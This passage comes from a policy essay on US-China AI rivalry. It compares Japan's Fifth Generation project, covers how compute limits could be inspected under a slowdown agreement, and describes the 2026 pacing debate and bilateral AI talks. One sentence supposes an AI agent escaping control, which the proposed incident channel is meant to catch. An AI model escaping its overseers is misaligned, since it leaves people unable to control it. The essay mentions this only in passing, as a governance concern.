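By 1992 the Japanese institute had built working machines with hundreds of processors and trained many researchers, but it had not produced the planned computers that could converse or translate. Ordinary computers had become faster and cheaper, and few companies wanted specialised logic machines. The ministry offered the software free to anyone. The American and British programmes produced useful research but also missed their most ambitious goals.

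Foreigners were right that the state directed this project. A ministry had chosen the goal, created the institute and paid for the work. But they overestimated what this direction could achieve. The ministry had committed itself to an approach that the market soon overtook, and the project was small, at about $40 million a year when IBM alone was spending well over $1 billion a year on research and development. The rival programmes were not wholly wasted, but the fear that prompted them was a poor basis for deciding what to build.

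The comparison with China has limits. Japan was an American ally, and its project had little to do with weapons. Chinese companies are also using methods that already work, so they are more likely to succeed than Fuchi's institute was, even though the Chinese state has given them less central direction.

### What direction means for an agreement

If one Chinese agency ran a single AGI project, Xi could stop it with one decision. American negotiators would know whom to bargain with, and inspectors might have only a few sites to watch. But Xi could restart the project just as easily, perhaps in secret, so a promise to stop would be worth little without inspections.

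An agreement to slow a dispersed industry would require each government to set a rule for all its developers, such as a limit on the computing power used in one training run, and to have a way to catch those who broke it. Inspectors might check chip sales, electricity use and the largest data centres. China already monitors computing power nationally, but its filing rules do not cover models that a company never releases. The US government would have to regulate several of the world's richest companies.

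Concentration would make inspection easier even without state direction, because inspectors would have fewer developers and sites to watch. Open models are harder to control, because a company that stops training new ones still cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

A mistaken belief that the Chinese state centrally directs AI development could ruin such talks. If Americans asked Xi to end a programme that did not exist, his denial would look like a lie. Or he might pledge to end it, giving up nothing, while private laboratories carried on as before.

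### The pacing debate and the talks of autumn 2026

In September 2026 some of the companies that had warned about China began to talk about slowing down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed pacing. Both companies had warned about DeepSeek 18 months earlier, so concern about Chinese competition evidently did not prevent the two men from supporting restraint.

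Others still described AI as a contest. Rendall and colleagues quote an August essay by Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favouring measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They also quote President Trump, who wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said of the United States, "We are leading China, and all others". Chinese official language tends to present the United States as an obstacle. In March 2023, the State Council cited foreign "containment" as a reason to become self-reliant in technology more quickly. Chinese officials may see the country's chip factories as protection against the next export ban, even if Americans may take them as a bid for dominance.

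After Trump met Xi in September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and said both sides had accepted the name. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term "Super Intelligence". The American title focuses on the most powerful systems, while the Chinese one could cover any kind of AI.

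The governments planned a further exchange by November. A channel for incidents could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, which is useful even if both countries are racing. Neither government would learn from it how many chips the other had given to its largest training run. The talks could lower each side's estimate of *p* in the game, but only if each government could check some of what the other told it.
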